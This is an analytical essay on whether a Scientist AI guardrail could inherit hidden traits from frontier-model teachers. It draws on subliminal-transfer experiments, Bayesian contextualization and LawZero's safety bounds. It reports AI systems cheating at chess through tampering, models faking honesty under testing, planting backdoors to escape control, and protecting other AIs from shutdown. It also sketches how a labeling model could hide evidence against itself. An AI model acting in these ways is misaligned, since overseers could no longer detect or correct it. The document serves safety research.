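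The teachers also acquired their preference more naturally than by repeating one sentence pattern. Each trained on about 8,000 synthetic documents on unrelated topics that mentioned in passing how popular an animal was. One describes an autumn festival where children carry animal-shaped lanterns, and bear lanterns are the usual favourite. During distillation, filters excluded documents and continuations that mentioned the animal. The control students learned from placebo teachers, which had trained on similar documents without animals.

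The researchers first tested all 100 ordered teacher-student pairs of ten versions of Pythia-160M for preferences for bears and lions. Every student preferred the animal more than its control did, and pairs built from the same model had no consistent advantage over the others. With number lists, by contrast, students built from the teacher's own base model gained far more than the others.

The next experiment tested the bear preference on 30 pairs of different models, including Pythia models of several sizes, another OLMo model trained by AMD, and two Qwen models from different generations. In 26 pairs, the student's average gain was at least two percentage points and clearly above zero. In 13 pairs, the student gained more from the unrelated teacher than from a teacher built on its own base model. The difference was about 30 percentage points when the AMD model taught Pythia-410M or Pythia-1B.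 A stronger preference in the unrelated teacher cannot fully explain this, because in five of the 13 pairs the unrelated teacher had the weaker preference.

Limiting the amount of training data would give little protection. A few hundred distinct texts, each used many times, produced about 90 per cent as much transfer as 20,000 distinct texts.

Soft labels contain much more information than single words, so a student's starting weights plausibly matter less when it trains on them, as in the network with two parameters. Soft labels can also carry a preference directly. The continuations never mention bears, but the teacher assigns a probability to the word "bear" at every position, and a teacher that likes bears tends to set it too high. Tang and colleagues found that transfer dropped sharply when they removed animal names from the calculation. Much of the effect therefore comes from a preference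 that is visible in the labels, though not in the text.

A Predictor's builders would face this stronger form of transfer only if they used soft labels, which anyone can compute for an open model. These results are evidence against assuming that an open teacher is safe because it comes from a different family than the student.

### Strong teachers and receptive students

How much of a trait passes between two models can depend heavily on which one is the teacher. With soft labels, Pythia-160M passed the bear preference to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion parameters about as well as to another copy of itself, but it acquired little of the preference from any of them. Transfer failed in four of the 30 pairs, all with Pythia-160M as the student and a teacher of at least a billion parameters.

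Size doesn't explain the pattern, so it isn't reassuring that a Predictor might well be smaller than the frontier model that taught it. Among Pythia models with 1, 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, neither large-to-small nor small-to-large transfer was clearly stronger. With number lists, transfer from Pythia-410M to Pythia-160M was, if anything, stronger than the reverse after adjusting for how likely each student was to name a dog before training.

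Transfer was also asymmetric between models of the same size. One retrained version of Pythia-160M, with a slightly different learning-rate decay schedule, passed a preference for dogs strongly to two other versions but acquired little from either. The OLMo models trained on different datasets showed similar asymmetries.

*Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a smaller experiment that also found that some models teach or learn better than others. It used five versions of Pythia-410M with different random seeds, and the trait was a leaning towards entertainment topics. The teacher's probabilities determined which of two existing answers to each question the student should learn to prefer, so the teacher wrote none of the training text. This is closer to using a frontier model as a labeller than training on number lists is. Students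 with the teacher's seed had no clear advantage. Most of the transfer occurred among two of the five seeds, and one teacher's choices affected all the students more than the other teachers' choices did. With one trait and five models, this is weak evidence, but it agrees with the larger study.

A trait's failure to pass between one pair of models is therefore weak evidence about another pair, or even about the same pair with the roles reversed. If a trait did not pass from a frontier model to a small trial version of the Predictor, the builders could not assume the same would hold for the full-sized version.

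### How the two abilities develop

Pythia's developers saved copies of each model at many points during its 143,000 steps of pretraining. Tang and colleagues used these checkpoints to find out when a model becomes able to pass on a preference and when it becomes able to acquire one.

For number lists, they took 13 checkpoints from the later part of training and tested every combination of teacher and student. A simple formula described the results well:

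M ≈ a × b

Here M is the student's gain, a measures how well the teacher's checkpoint transmits the trait, and b measures how readily the student's checkpoint acquires it. With a small correction for pairs of checkpoints that were close together in training, the formula accounted for 95 to 98 per cent of the variation in the Pythia models. It held less well for one of the four OLMo models tested.

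Under the formula, transfer can be asymmetric. Suppose checkpoint A has a = 0.9 and b = 0.2, while checkpoint B has a = 0.5 and b = 0.8. The gain is 0.72 when A teaches B but only 0.10 when B teaches A. When A teaches a copy of itself, the gain is 0.18, which is less than when it teaches B. Similarly, in Pythia-160M, teachers from step 85,000 passed more of the preference to students from later checkpoints than to students from their own.

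Both abilities were weak in the earlier checkpoints and increased sharply later, at a time that varied between models. The early teachers' preference was already close to the maximum after fine-tuning, so a weak preference does not explain the weak abilities in those checkpoints.

With soft labels, both abilities appeared much sooner. The ability to transmit arose first, between steps 1,000 and 2,000, and the ability to acquire followed between steps 2,000 and 4,000. In all 33 sets of comparisons, a teacher from step 2,000 passed the preference to students from late in training, while late teachers passed almost nothing to a student from step 2,000. The researchers caution that they cannot attribute the earlier onset to soft labels alone, because these teachers had also acquired their preference in a different way.

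### What a Predictor without language could pick up

A Predictor with random weights would start even earlier in training than these checkpoints. It would have no representation of bears, or of liking something, that slight regularities in a teacher's output could strengthen. A similar lack could explain why early students acquire almost nothing, though the experiments don't establish the reason. The same would presumably apply to a tendency to play down risks, since a network could hardly learn to do so before it represented risks in some form.

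This protection would probably not last long. Pythia processes about two million tokens per training step, so it reached step 4,000 after about eight billion tokens, less than 3 per cent of its training. A Predictor has a different objective and might become receptive at an earlier or later point. But it has to represent the content of statements to estimate whether they are true, so it could not be useful while it remained in the resistant stage.

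The order of training might therefore matter. If builders trained the Predictor on human data first and then refined it on a frontier model's outputs, they would introduce those outputs when it was most receptive to the teacher's traits. Putting the teacher's text first might be safer, because the student could learn grammar from that text before it could acquire the teacher's preferences. However, Tang and colleagues measured each student straight after distillation, without continuing its ordinary pretraining. Early exposure might change the weights in a way that affects behaviour only after further training. Their soft-label students also trained for only 625 steps and adjusted only a small set of added parameters, whereas a distilled Predictor would adjust all its weights over a far longer period.

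Longer training on a teacher's outputs can also increase transfer between different models. When Pythia students shared their teacher's base model, the preference often peaked after three to ten passes through the teacher's number lists and then declined. When the base models differed, the average preference was still rising after 20 passes. In two of 72 comparisons, a student with a different base model eventually overtook the student that shared the teacher's, but in both cases the two base models had the same initial weights and text order. With OLMo models, by contrast, transfer between different models peaked after a few passes, fell somewhat and levelled off.

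New examples may increase transfer more than repeated ones. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* found that, for students that shared the teacher's base model, more distinct number lists increased transfer, while further passes through a small set did not have the same effect. Full fine-tuning, which changes all of a model's parameters, needed far more examples to pass on the trait than training a small set of added parameters did. A distilled Predictor might train on far more teacher text than these students did, so a failure to transfer after 10,000 examples would be poor evidence that the Predictor was safe.

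### Small models and harmless preferences

Most of Tang and colleagues' detailed experiments used models with 160 million parameters, and the largest teacher had only 6.9 billion. None of the models had been trained as a chat assistant. Larger and more thoroughly trained models could transmit or acquire traits quite differently, and these results don't indicate whether they would do so more or less readily.

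The soft-label experiments also needed compatible tokenizers. Where a teacher's and a student's token lists differed, the researchers used only the part that matched. Pythia and OLMo have similar tokenizers, so even the number-list results between them don't show what would happen with very different tokenizers.

The strongest number-list results between Pythia models often required many passes through the same 10,000 lists, which made the students worse at predicting ordinary text. No developer would accept such damage in a useful model. But the researchers could detect transfer after much shorter training, and the OLMo students lost hardly any language ability. The Pythia teachers' data were also unusual. The typical teacher with a preference for dogs stopped after about two numbers, whereas the original model wrote nearly 13.

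The traits in all these experiments were harmless preferences for animals, trees and colours, and the leaning towards entertainment. *Beyond Owls* shows that hidden transfer can involve more than preferences when the student and teacher share a base model. In one experiment, the researchers steered a teacher to cheat at computer chess by tampering with the game, and then trained students on its number lists. The students tried to cheat in 58.3 per cent of games, compared with 10.9 per cent for the original model. In another, the teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student did so for 23.5 per cent of such prompts and never for prompts with men's names, although the student's training data contained neither names nor French.

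In one experiment, a complex skill partly passed to the student through soft labels but not through hard ones. The teacher had learned to predict the outputs of a small, randomly generated neural network. A student trained on the teacher's probabilities for unrelated text could account for 38 per cent of the variation in those outputs, while a student trained on the teacher's sampled words could account for none. If the same holds between unlike models, hard labels would protect a Predictor from complicated traits better than from simple ones. But the students in these experiments shared their teachers' base models, so the results do not show whether a tendency to cheat crosses between unrelated networks as easily as a liking for bears.

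## The view that Bayesian training turns a teacher's traits into evidence

In nearly all the experiments on hidden transfer, the student learned to reproduce what its teacher had written or predicted. A Scientist AI Predictor would instead have to work out why a frontier model wrote a given paragraph, and the paragraph's truth is only one possible reason. On this view, a teacher's flattery or deceit is a fact about the teacher that the student can learn without becoming flattering or deceitful itself.

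Bengio and colleagues make the general argument with human text in mind and never mention teacher models or distillation. Applying their argument to text from a frontier model is an inference, and so are the objections to it, except those that Bengio and colleagues raise themselves.

### Records of who said what

Under contextualization, a training record counts as a fact only if it is a directly measured value, the output of a program, or a proven statement. Everything else, from tweets to the claims in scientific papers, becomes a communication act, a record that a named source said something at a particular place and time. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) calls this step a "truthification pipeline" because it replaces a claim x, which may be false, with the true statement that somebody wrote x.

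A frontier model's output would fit this format easily. Suppose someone asks a model M whether a software library is safe to install, and M answers yes. The record would be that M gave this answer to this question on this date. Training on the record should teach the student what M tends to say, whereas ordinary training on the answer makes the student more likely to call the library safe.

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* concludes that the Predictor "has no incentive to imitate undesirable forms of text". It contrasts this with Anthropic's finding that ordinary models become more likely to misbehave after training on text that merely mentions the misbehaviour.

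A Predictor that modeled only who had said what would be useless as a guardrail, so it must also estimate whether the claims are true. The generator, which Bengio and colleagues call the Explainer, proposes possible causes of each record, and the Predictor assigns them probabilities. These causes are latent variables, meaning the data do not show their values directly. If a record contains somebody's claim that x, the Explainer must include "x is true" among the possible causes. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, Bengio compared the Predictor to a psychologist who looks for the reasons behind what a person says instead of simply believing it.

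Bengio and colleagues expect the Predictor to explain what people write mostly through facts. If a compound has some property, that one fact can explain what many people have written about it in different settings. Without that fact, the Predictor would need a separate explanation for each statement. They present this as an assumption that still needs testing on a working system.

### One claim from one teacher

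Some arithmetic shows what this approach can achieve. Let x be the statement that the library is safe, and suppose the student initially gives it a probability of 0.5. M asserts x with probability 0.9 if it is true and 0.3 if it is false. After M asserts it, Bayes' rule gives

P(x | M asserted x) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75

If the sorting step had wrongly recorded x as an established fact, its probability would be 1. No later evidence could reduce it, because treating x as observed rules out every possibility in which x is false.

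Now suppose that M calls almost everything safe. It asserts x with probability 0.9 if the library is safe and 0.8 if it isn't. Its assertion is then very weak evidence, and the right estimate is 0.9/1.7, or about 0.53. A student that still used the old figures would answer 0.75. The student therefore needs to know how far to trust M, as well as that the claim came from M.

The strongest argument for the Bayesian design is that the student can learn whether M is slanted. Suppose the student starts by giving equal weight to the reliable and the slanted account of M. It then puts the probability that the library is safe at 0.62. Suppose the data also cover ten other libraries that tests have shown to be unsafe, and M called eight of them safe. That record is about 200 times more likely if M is slanted than if it is reliable, so the student's estimate for the first library falls to 0.53. Nobody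 has to notice the slant or filter it out. In ordinary distillation, the eight false assurances would train the student to give similar ones.

M's bad behaviour might even be useful to a guardrail, which needs information about how frontier models mislead people. Bengio and colleagues similarly argue that when data seem to come from a malicious agent, an accurate posterior would give that agent's harmful plans a high probability, which would make the guardrail more cautious.

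Repetition is a further difficulty, since a teacher can produce any number of records. If M asserts x ten times and the student treats the assertions as independent, each one triples the odds, bringing them to 59,049 to 1, a probability of 0.99998. But M may give the same fixed answer about the library whenever somebody asks. In that case the later answers add no information, and the right estimate is still 0.75.

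Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the Predictor would not treat the claim that the Earth is flat as true just because many people said so, since a shared false belief could explain their statements better. The same reasoning applies to a million outputs from one model, provided the student connects them to a common source. The source labels make this connection possible but don't guarantee it. Outputs from different frontier models may not be independent either, because these models are trained on much of the same text and sometimes on each other's outputs.

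The student detected M's slant only because someone had tested ten libraries. Bengio acknowledged in the same interview that most topics people would want to ask about have no established truth to train on, only what people have said. A teacher could be accurate on claims people can check and slanted on the rest. Training with human feedback might well produce this pattern, since raters can penalize only the errors they notice. The checkable records would then make M look reliable, and the student would give too much weight to M's slanted claims on subjects nobody can check.

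### The posterior as target

Bengio and colleagues require a training objective J that only the Bayesian posterior Pₙ minimizes:

J(Pₙ) = 0, and J(Q) > 0 for every other Predictor Q

This requirement could help against hidden traits as well as visible ones. Distillation trains the student to match the teacher, including the teacher's traits. Under the Bayesian objective, a tendency to play down risks counts as an error unless the evidence supports it, so training pushes against the tendency whatever its source. With enough computation, the Predictor should approach Pₙ regardless of any traits it picked up earlier in training.

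The designers offer this limiting case as a fallback for readers who doubt their main safety theorem. It requires the guardrail to be safe when it uses the exact posterior, and it does not show how close a real training run would get to that limit.

### No reward for consequences

The other main requirement is consequence invariance. LawZero illustrates the problem this addresses with the example of a footballer on Brazil's team who wants to predict the team's World Cup results. He can make his forecast accurate by predicting a loss and then playing badly. A Predictor whose answers affect the world might learn a similar strategy if training rewarded it when its forecasts later came true.

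The rule therefore forbids any training signal that rewards, penalizes or selects a Predictor for the effects of using its answers. This applies to choosing between saved versions of the network as well as to updating the weights. The Predictor can still learn to forecast the consequences of an action, including the release of its own answer. If those consequences happen, the developers may record them in a larger dataset for a new training run, but they must not feed them back into the current one.

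Bengio and colleagues also state the rule mathematically. If two futures follow from the same past and are equally probable under the prior, swapping them throughout the problem should leave training the same, except with the two futures exchanged.

One of the designers' examples is a number that moves one step left or right each turn, and is more likely to go right if the Predictor's published forecast favours right. A Predictor with a goal could drive the number towards +5 by favouring right whenever it was below 5 and left whenever it was above. An invariant Predictor could not do this, because swapping left and right turns +5 into −5, so any pull towards one must come with an equal pull towards the other. It could still pull the number towards 0, because the swap leaves 0 unchanged. The designers acknowledge this gap.

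### The safety bound

These requirements rule out a direct reward for dangerous behaviour, but a training run could still produce a dangerous Predictor by chance. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind its guardrail raises the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a chosen limit, compared with never giving an answer. (Log-odds are the logarithm of the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't.) They then group all possible Predictors into bands with similar values of J, so that each band contains networks about equally far from the posterior. The theorem is

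P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

R_shell is the largest share of dangerous networks in any band at initialization. C_bad is an upper bound on the factor by which training can multiply the share in any band. If R_shell is one in a billion and C_bad is 1,000, then at most one network in a million is dangerous in any band after training, so the average over all bands is also at most one in a million.

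The proof is only this averaging argument. The substantive claim is that both numbers are small. To illustrate this for R_shell, the designers imagine a Predictor that guards a mental-health chatbot. To seriously harm 100 users, it might have to misjudge 100 risky replies for each of them, or 10,000 in all. If one network in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The designers call this figure illustrative, and the theorem does not assume independence. They concede that neither R_shell nor C_bad can be computed directly in practice.

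The argument depends heavily on an unstructured initialization, meaning starting weights that contain no organized pattern of behaviour. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the guarantee covers anything a randomly initialized network could do only by incredible luck. If a pretrained network already tends to excuse certain harms, its errors are coordinated before the new training starts, and there is no reason to expect R_shell to be tiny. LawZero's decision against pretrained weights is consistent with this reasoning.

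A developer could follow that decision but lose its benefit by starting with random weights, distilling a frontier model into the network, and only then training it on the Bayesian objective. The network would no longer be random when the Bayesian phase began. The theorem can still treat distillation as part of training, but C_bad must then account for distillation's whole effect. If the initial share of dangerous networks was 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ and distillation raised it to one in a hundred, C_bad would have to be at least 10¹⁹⁹⁹⁸. The theorem would remain true, but its upper limit on the risk would be at least one per cent, far too high for a guardrail against catastrophes.

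The designers expect C_bad to be small because nothing in the training data should indicate where the dangerous networks lie. Training could favour them only through an accidental correlation. But if a teacher consistently plays down one kind of harm, its outputs might indicate where those networks lie.

### Copying a teacher's probabilities

Whether a teacher's outputs have this effect depends first on how the developer uses them. Most directly, the developer can ask a frontier model for the probability of harm and train the student to give the same number. The training target is then the teacher's estimate instead of the posterior, so the training no longer meets the requirement on J.

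Mixing the two objectives does not solve the problem. Suppose a share λ of the training signal comes from the teacher's estimate t and the rest from the posterior p. With the usual logarithmic loss, the best answer for the student is

q = (1 − λ)p + λt

If the posterior probability of harm is 4 per cent, the teacher's estimate is 1 per cent and λ is one half, further training will move the student's estimate towards 2.5 per cent instead of 4. A guardrail with a 3 per cent limit would then allow an action it should block.

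LawZero could fairly reply that such a system is not a Scientist AI Predictor. The Scientist AI design would store the number as a communication act, recording that M estimated the risk at 1 per cent, and the student would have to learn how M's estimates relate to what happens. This is safer, but it loses some of the efficiency that made distillation attractive. The student would need enough independent evidence to learn how reliable the teacher is, which is scarcest on the subjects where a developer would most want a teacher's help.

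### One network for both kinds of question

Even when every record is labeled correctly, the Predictor must still predict what M writes. Bengio said in his 2025 talk that a query in the reported form, which asks what somebody would say, gets the same kind of answer a language model would give. The Predictor's weights would therefore contain an imitation of M, including its tendency to flatter or deceive. The design depends on this imitation not affecting the answers to factual queries.

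Hidden transfer is a reason to doubt that it would. LawZero argues that the Predictor has no incentive to imitate bad behaviour, but the students in Cloud and colleagues' experiments had no incentive to like owls either. They trained only on numbers, and their preference changed because the same weights affected both the numbers they produced and the animals they preferred. In the digit experiment, training on three meaningless outputs changed a network's answers on ten others. By analogy, learning to predict M's words could shift the Predictor's estimates of what is true, even though no record trained it to believe M.

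The analogy is limited because those effects were strongest when student and teacher shared a starting point, and a Predictor with random weights would not share one with M. The Bayesian objective would also train the factual answers directly, whereas the digit experiment did not train the ten digit outputs. A shift that made the factual answers less accurate would raise the loss, so training would tend to correct it. This correction would be weakest on questions with little evidence, where a shifted estimate fits the data almost as well as the right one.

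### Rewards in the teacher's past

Consequence invariance restricts how developers train the Predictor, but not how a company trained the teacher. A frontier model that learned from human feedback writes in ways that earned approval, so its outputs reflect selection for consequences, which the rule forbids in the Predictor's own training. A developer could follow the rule exactly and still fill the dataset with such outputs.

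The mathematical form of the rule doesn't close this gap. Bengio and colleagues prove that the posterior satisfies consequence invariance, but their proof uses only two facts about the set-up, that the dataset belongs to the past and that the prior treats the swapped futures alike. The proof would still hold if a deceptive model had written every record.

Besides invariance, the designers require that the prior and the dataset serve purely as evidence, and that nobody has chosen the data to produce a particular effect once the Predictor is in use. They think choosing such data would be difficult, especially after contextualization, and very unlikely to happen by accident. A reward-trained teacher falls somewhere between sabotage and accident, because nobody aimed its outputs at the Predictor, but its training favoured text that influences readers.

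A defender could answer that human writers also want approval, and that the design exists to cope with their motives. This is a good reply, but people want different things and contradict one another, which helps a reader discount each of them. A single teacher's slant could be the same across a billion records.

The problem would be worse if the teacher were also the agent that the guardrail monitors. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that an agent trained by reinforcement learning might find loopholes in a guardrail if it had data on which actions the guardrail had rejected. If that agent then wrote training text for the next Predictor, the first Predictor's answers would have shaped the second one's data through their effects on the agent. The rule allows developers to record past consequences for a later run, so it would not obviously forbid this.

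### When the data move the target

Bengio and colleagues define a dangerous Predictor by its expected harm under the posterior, because nobody has access to the true probabilities. If a teacher's slant distorts the posterior, it distorts both the training target and the measure of danger. A Predictor that matched the distorted posterior perfectly could then count as safe while underestimating a real hazard. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems do not settle whether the posterior captures the relevant hazards, and they leave deliberately engineered data and priors out of scope.

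They do give a partial answer on poisoned records, which are false or misleading records that somebody has planted. Such a record is evidence only that a source said something, and its claim has to be weighed against other explanations. When an audience member at Bengio's talk raised the same worry, Bengio added that developers must secure the data pipeline, so that text labelled as coming from a web page really comes from it. Labelling the source correctly is easy for text that a developer generates with a known model, but harder for text on the open web, where a frontier model's writing may appear under a person's name. The student would then attribute the frontier model's slant to that person.

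Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their answer doesn't cover attacks that systematically affect the training distribution. A dataset written largely by one teacher could have a similar effect without an attacker. The Explainer must consider whether x is true each time M asserts x, but it isn't required to consider whether M understates risks of that sort. In the library example, a student that never considered that M might be slanted would stay at 0.75, regardless of the test results for other libraries.

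Heavy use of one teacher could also change how the Predictor interprets words. The design relies on many authors, languages and kinds of evidence to fix the meaning of a statement such as "this action is harmful". If most of the sentences containing "harmful" came from M, the Predictor might learn M's usage, and its estimates would then be accurate for a slightly different meaning of the word. Bengio said in the talk that he could not completely rule out a drift in meaning. He suggested testing whether the Predictor's use of language matches that of a normal language model, but this test would not reveal a slant the two shared.

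### A language model as the sorter

The formal paper leaves the choice of sorter open, but Bengio was more definite in his 80,000 Hours interview with Rob Wiblin. Wiblin suggested that an early version could use language models to label who said what, when and where, and to compile a set of basically verified facts, with some human oversight and nothing controversial to begin with. Bengio replied that this was "exactly the plan", so the labelling version of the middle path is more than hypothetical.

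This gives the labelling model influence where the design is most sensitive. Marking M's claim as a fact raises the estimate in the library example from 0.75 to 1. The designers expect rare errors of this kind and propose data-quality checks and greater caution in high-stakes use. But errors that come from a trait would cluster on the subjects the trait concerns rather than occur at random.

The labels can also hide evidence against a teacher. Suppose M sorted the records for the ten unsafe libraries. It labelled eight test results as claims and its own eight assurances as facts, and labelled the records for the other two libraries correctly. M would then appear to be right about all ten. A student that began undecided about M would infer that M is probably reliable, and its estimate for the new library would be 0.73 instead of 0.53. Using one model as both teacher and sorter is therefore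 riskier than using it in either role alone.

Strict rules would leave the sorter less to decide. If only instrument readings, program outputs and machine-checked proofs counted as facts, ordinary software could identify most of them, and a language model would only have to fill in sources and dates. But the designers' own examples are looser. LawZero lists "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" among its factual statements, and Bengio and colleagues list "The Earth orbits the Sun". Both are well established, but neither is a single measurement, the output of a program or a proof. A person or a model has to decide which scientific conclusions are settled enough to include.

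Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the mathematics behind the safety bound probably would not hold for an early, "scrappy" version of the system, because it would not meet all the conditions. He thought such a version would probably still be fine as a guardrail, and that deploying it would allow time to build a better one.

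## The view that frontier models should be kept out of the training

Random starting weights and Bayesian training might each protect a Predictor from a teacher's traits, but nobody has tested either on a Predictor. A developer who never used a frontier model's text or labels would not need these protections, but would have to pay for a full training run, find another way to sort the data, and wait longer for a working guardrail.

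LawZero has taken only part of this position, since its rule concerns the Predictor's starting weights.

### The rule on starting weights

In a remark about errors in the training data, Bengio and colleagues say that the Predictor "is not initialized from a pre-trained LLM" (a large language model). They base the rule there on their safety guarantees, not on concerns about deception or hidden goals. The guarantees assume that the Predictor has learned what statements mean from a large enough body of contextualized data, and they also require it to train only on such data. A language model has learned from raw text, where "the library is safe" looks the same in a test report as in an advertisement. Wiblin explained to 80,000 Hours listeners that a Predictor would see claims and facts tagged differently from the start, so it should not confuse the two.

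The same remark allows for experiments that fine-tune a pretrained language model on the new objective, because they could provide evidence of the design's advantages in safety and reasoning. If such a model lost its tendency to flatter or deceive, that would suggest the Bayesian objective can overcome these traits even in a model that starts with them. If the model kept them, the experiment would not show whether a new network would have avoided them.

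LawZero has always planned to work with other people's models. When it launched in June 2025, it intended to start with open-source models and scale up through partnerships, according to Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI*. It had 15 employees and, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025), enough money for about 18 months. A year later, Patriquin (2026), in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, describes a similar plan, in which the immediate goal is a guardrail that attaches to existing models. LawZero's vice-president Catherine Saine hopes to build its method into the systems of companies such as Cohere, and mentions "a totally new model" only as a possible final step.

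The rule therefore covers the system in the safety proof, and not necessarily LawZero's first product.

### Starting weights in the safety argument

An appendix to the formal paper shows more exactly what random weights contribute. It refines the safety bound for networks whose overall error is about the same. In simplified notation, the refined bound is

ln(share of dangerous networks) ≤ T + I + N − S

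S measures how rare a dangerous pattern of errors is among such networks. N is the logarithm of the number of dangerous patterns. I measures how much the starting weights favour dangerous networks, and T measures how much training can favour them through accidental correlations.

Suppose, for illustration, that S is 1,000, N and T are 50 each, and I is zero. The share of dangerous networks is then at most e⁻⁹⁰⁰, which is negligible. If pretrained weights raised I to 900, the upper bound would be e⁰, or 1, so it would no longer restrict the share.

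Random weights can even make I favourable. Bengio and colleagues point out that a new network can start with log-odds near zero, so that it gives every statement a probability of about 50 per cent, including the statement that an action will cause harm. Its log-odds would have to fall to about −4.6 before it put the probability of harm below 1 per cent. An untrained network therefore starts far from the confident underestimates of harm that would make it dangerous, whereas a pretrained network's starting estimates depend on its earlier training.

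The rule on starting weights keeps I small but does not limit T, through which a teacher's influence would enter. The most cautious view extends the rule to cover this influence too.

### What the rule leaves open

The requirement to train only on contextualized data already excludes the simplest form of distillation, in which a student learns to continue the teacher's raw text. It doesn't exclude records that a named model wrote something, or restrict who or what may label the data. Bengio and LawZero don't appear to have published a rule on either point.

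The closest thing to a statement of this view is a plea Bengio made to AI companies at the end of his 80,000 Hours interview. In the extracts Wiblin published, Bengio asks them not to let an untrusted AI system design the next generation of AI, because current models can often tell when they are being tested and may only be pretending to be honest. Earlier in the interview, he worried that such systems could plant backdoors in the code they write to help later versions escape control.

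Yet Bengio also endorsed using language models to label data for an early Predictor. The two positions are compatible if labelling doesn't count as design, since people would still choose the network and its objective, and could inspect any label. But the reason for the plea applies to labels too, because a model that behaves well only when it expects to be checked could label carefully during an audit and less carefully elsewhere. Strictly excluding frontier models would also mean keeping them out of the software work, because a coding assistant that wrote the data pipeline could influence every record even if it wrote none of the text.

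### Traits that come from human writing

Keeping frontier models out of the training would not remove every source of their bad traits. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that models inherit a drive for self-preservation from imitating people. Models also reportedly tend to protect other AIs from shutdown, even when that means disobeying instructions. Bengio finds this hard to explain by reinforcement learning and suspects that it also comes from imitation. A model with that tendency would be a poor teacher for a guardrail, which is meant to stop other AIs. If he is right about the cause, using a teacher that had only been pretrained would not avoid the problem.

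The online critique *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* uses this point to object to the design itself, arguing that training on human data leads back to a model that can play a malicious character. LawZero's answer is contextualization, but this also weakens the case for excluding frontier models, because if the Predictor can treat a human liar's words as mere evidence, it should be able to treat a model's words the same way.

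A single model's slant is still more uniform than the biases of many human authors. Experimenters have also so far observed hidden transfer only from one neural network to another, so human text may not carry that risk.

### Sorting the data without a frontier model

A clean build still needs contextualized data, for which the designers have published requirements but no algorithm.

Ordinary software could do the crudest version of the sorting, which is to record that a certain web address displayed a certain text on a certain date. Such a record is true whatever the text claims. But the Predictor also has to estimate whether each claim is true, so something must first extract the claims. If a forum reply reads "He says it's fine, but I wouldn't trust it," the sorter has to identify who "he" is and what "it" refers to, and detect that the writer doubts the claim. It must also rewrite sentences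 that are neither true nor false, so that "Red is the best color" becomes a statement about somebody's preference. Fixed rules handle such cases badly, and a web-scale dataset would contain far too many for people to process by hand, so the sorting would probably require a language model.

The sorter need not be a frontier model, and one reason to prefer a small model is that it needs less compute. As a rule of thumb, a network performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter to process a token and six to train on it. If a sorter as large as the Predictor read every token and wrote a record of equal length, it would add about two-thirds to the compute used for training. A sorter a tenth of that size would add about 7 per cent.

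A developer could train a small classifier from random weights on older human text and examples that people labelled. It would make more mistakes than a frontier model, but it would not have learned any habits from human feedback.

### AI-written text on the web

A developer who never queried a frontier model could still train on its writing. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the Predictor would use the same raw data as current models, which includes text from the web.

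The amount of AI-written text would depend on how much of the dataset is recent. For example, if a dataset drew equally on ten years of the web and AI wrote half the text from the last two, a tenth of the dataset would be AI-written.

The simplest remedy is to exclude everything published after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. This would remove most AI-written text, though not the machine translations and automated spam that were already common. It would also remove almost four years of information from the Predictor's training, a serious loss for a guardrail. The Predictor would have no information about recent software, whose flaws it might have to judge, and little about the agents it was meant to monitor. The studies of deception and self-preservation in AI systems that Bengio and colleagues cite all date from 2024 or later.

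Some of this loss is recoverable. Instrument readings and machine-checked proofs from after the cut-off could still enter the training data, because their reliability doesn't depend on who wrote them up. The design also lets the Predictor read new documents as context when it answers a query, without training on them, provided that they go through contextualization first. This matters for hidden transfer because Cloud and colleagues found that a model did not reliably pick up a teacher's preference from examples in its prompt. A false claim in a document could still mislead the Predictor, but removing the document would be much easier than removing its effect from the weights.

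### The cost of starting afresh

In Wiblin's summary, Bengio is not proposing to rebuild every part of AI from scratch, and a Scientist AI need not cost more than an ordinary model. Bengio and colleagues support this on theoretical grounds, claiming that a good Predictor would keep the predictive power of a language model while using the same architectures, data and computing power.

Bengio and colleagues argue that contextualization adds information to a text and removes none. To recover a language model's forecast for the word after "Take the tablet with", one could ask the Predictor how probable it is that the next word is "water", then repeat the question for "food", "milk" and every other possible word. Together, the answers would form an ordinary next-word forecast. A Predictor that answered such questions well would have to have learned what a language model learns. They say that this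 holds in principle and that they have not tested whether current training methods achieve it.

If they are right, a company that was about to train a new frontier model anyway could choose the Bayesian objective at little extra cost. A non-profit that wanted to match a frontier model with the same computing power would have to pay for a frontier training run, which Wiblin's summary puts at billions of dollars. Canada and Germany have committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars, but that also has to pay for researchers and a new office in Berlin. LawZero (2026) announced in July that NVIDIA had donated computing resources, but these are for training and evaluating core components of the system.

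Training could also take more computation than the claim suggests. The argument addresses what a Predictor could represent but not how quickly it would learn. During training, the Predictor must also assign probabilities to the possible explanations of each record. If it evaluated three explanations per record, each as long as the record, it would process four times as much text as a language model trained on the records alone.

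### The risk of waiting

Bengio has said that a guardrail must be "at least as smart" as the agent it monitors, according to Campus Technology. A guardrail built without frontier models would therefore have to catch up with them as they keep improving, without using their outputs for training, which is one of the quickest ways to catch up. Wiblin reports critics' worry that Scientist AI will arrive too late to matter. Bengio replies that he sees no better path, and that with such high stakes it would be irrational not to try, even without a guarantee of success. This is a good reason to pursue Scientist AI, but it does not settle whether to accept a longer delay to exclude frontier models.

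An example with invented figures shows what the choice depends on. Suppose a guardrail built with a frontier teacher is available now and prevents 60 per cent of the harm that AI agents would otherwise cause, while one built without a frontier teacher prevents 90 per cent but takes two more years. The table shows the remaining harm, where 1 is the harm from one year with no guardrail.

| Policy | Over 5 years | Over 10 years |
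|---|---|---|
| Teacher-trained guardrail now | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Clean guardrail after two years | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| Teacher-trained now, clean after two years | 1.1 | 1.6 |

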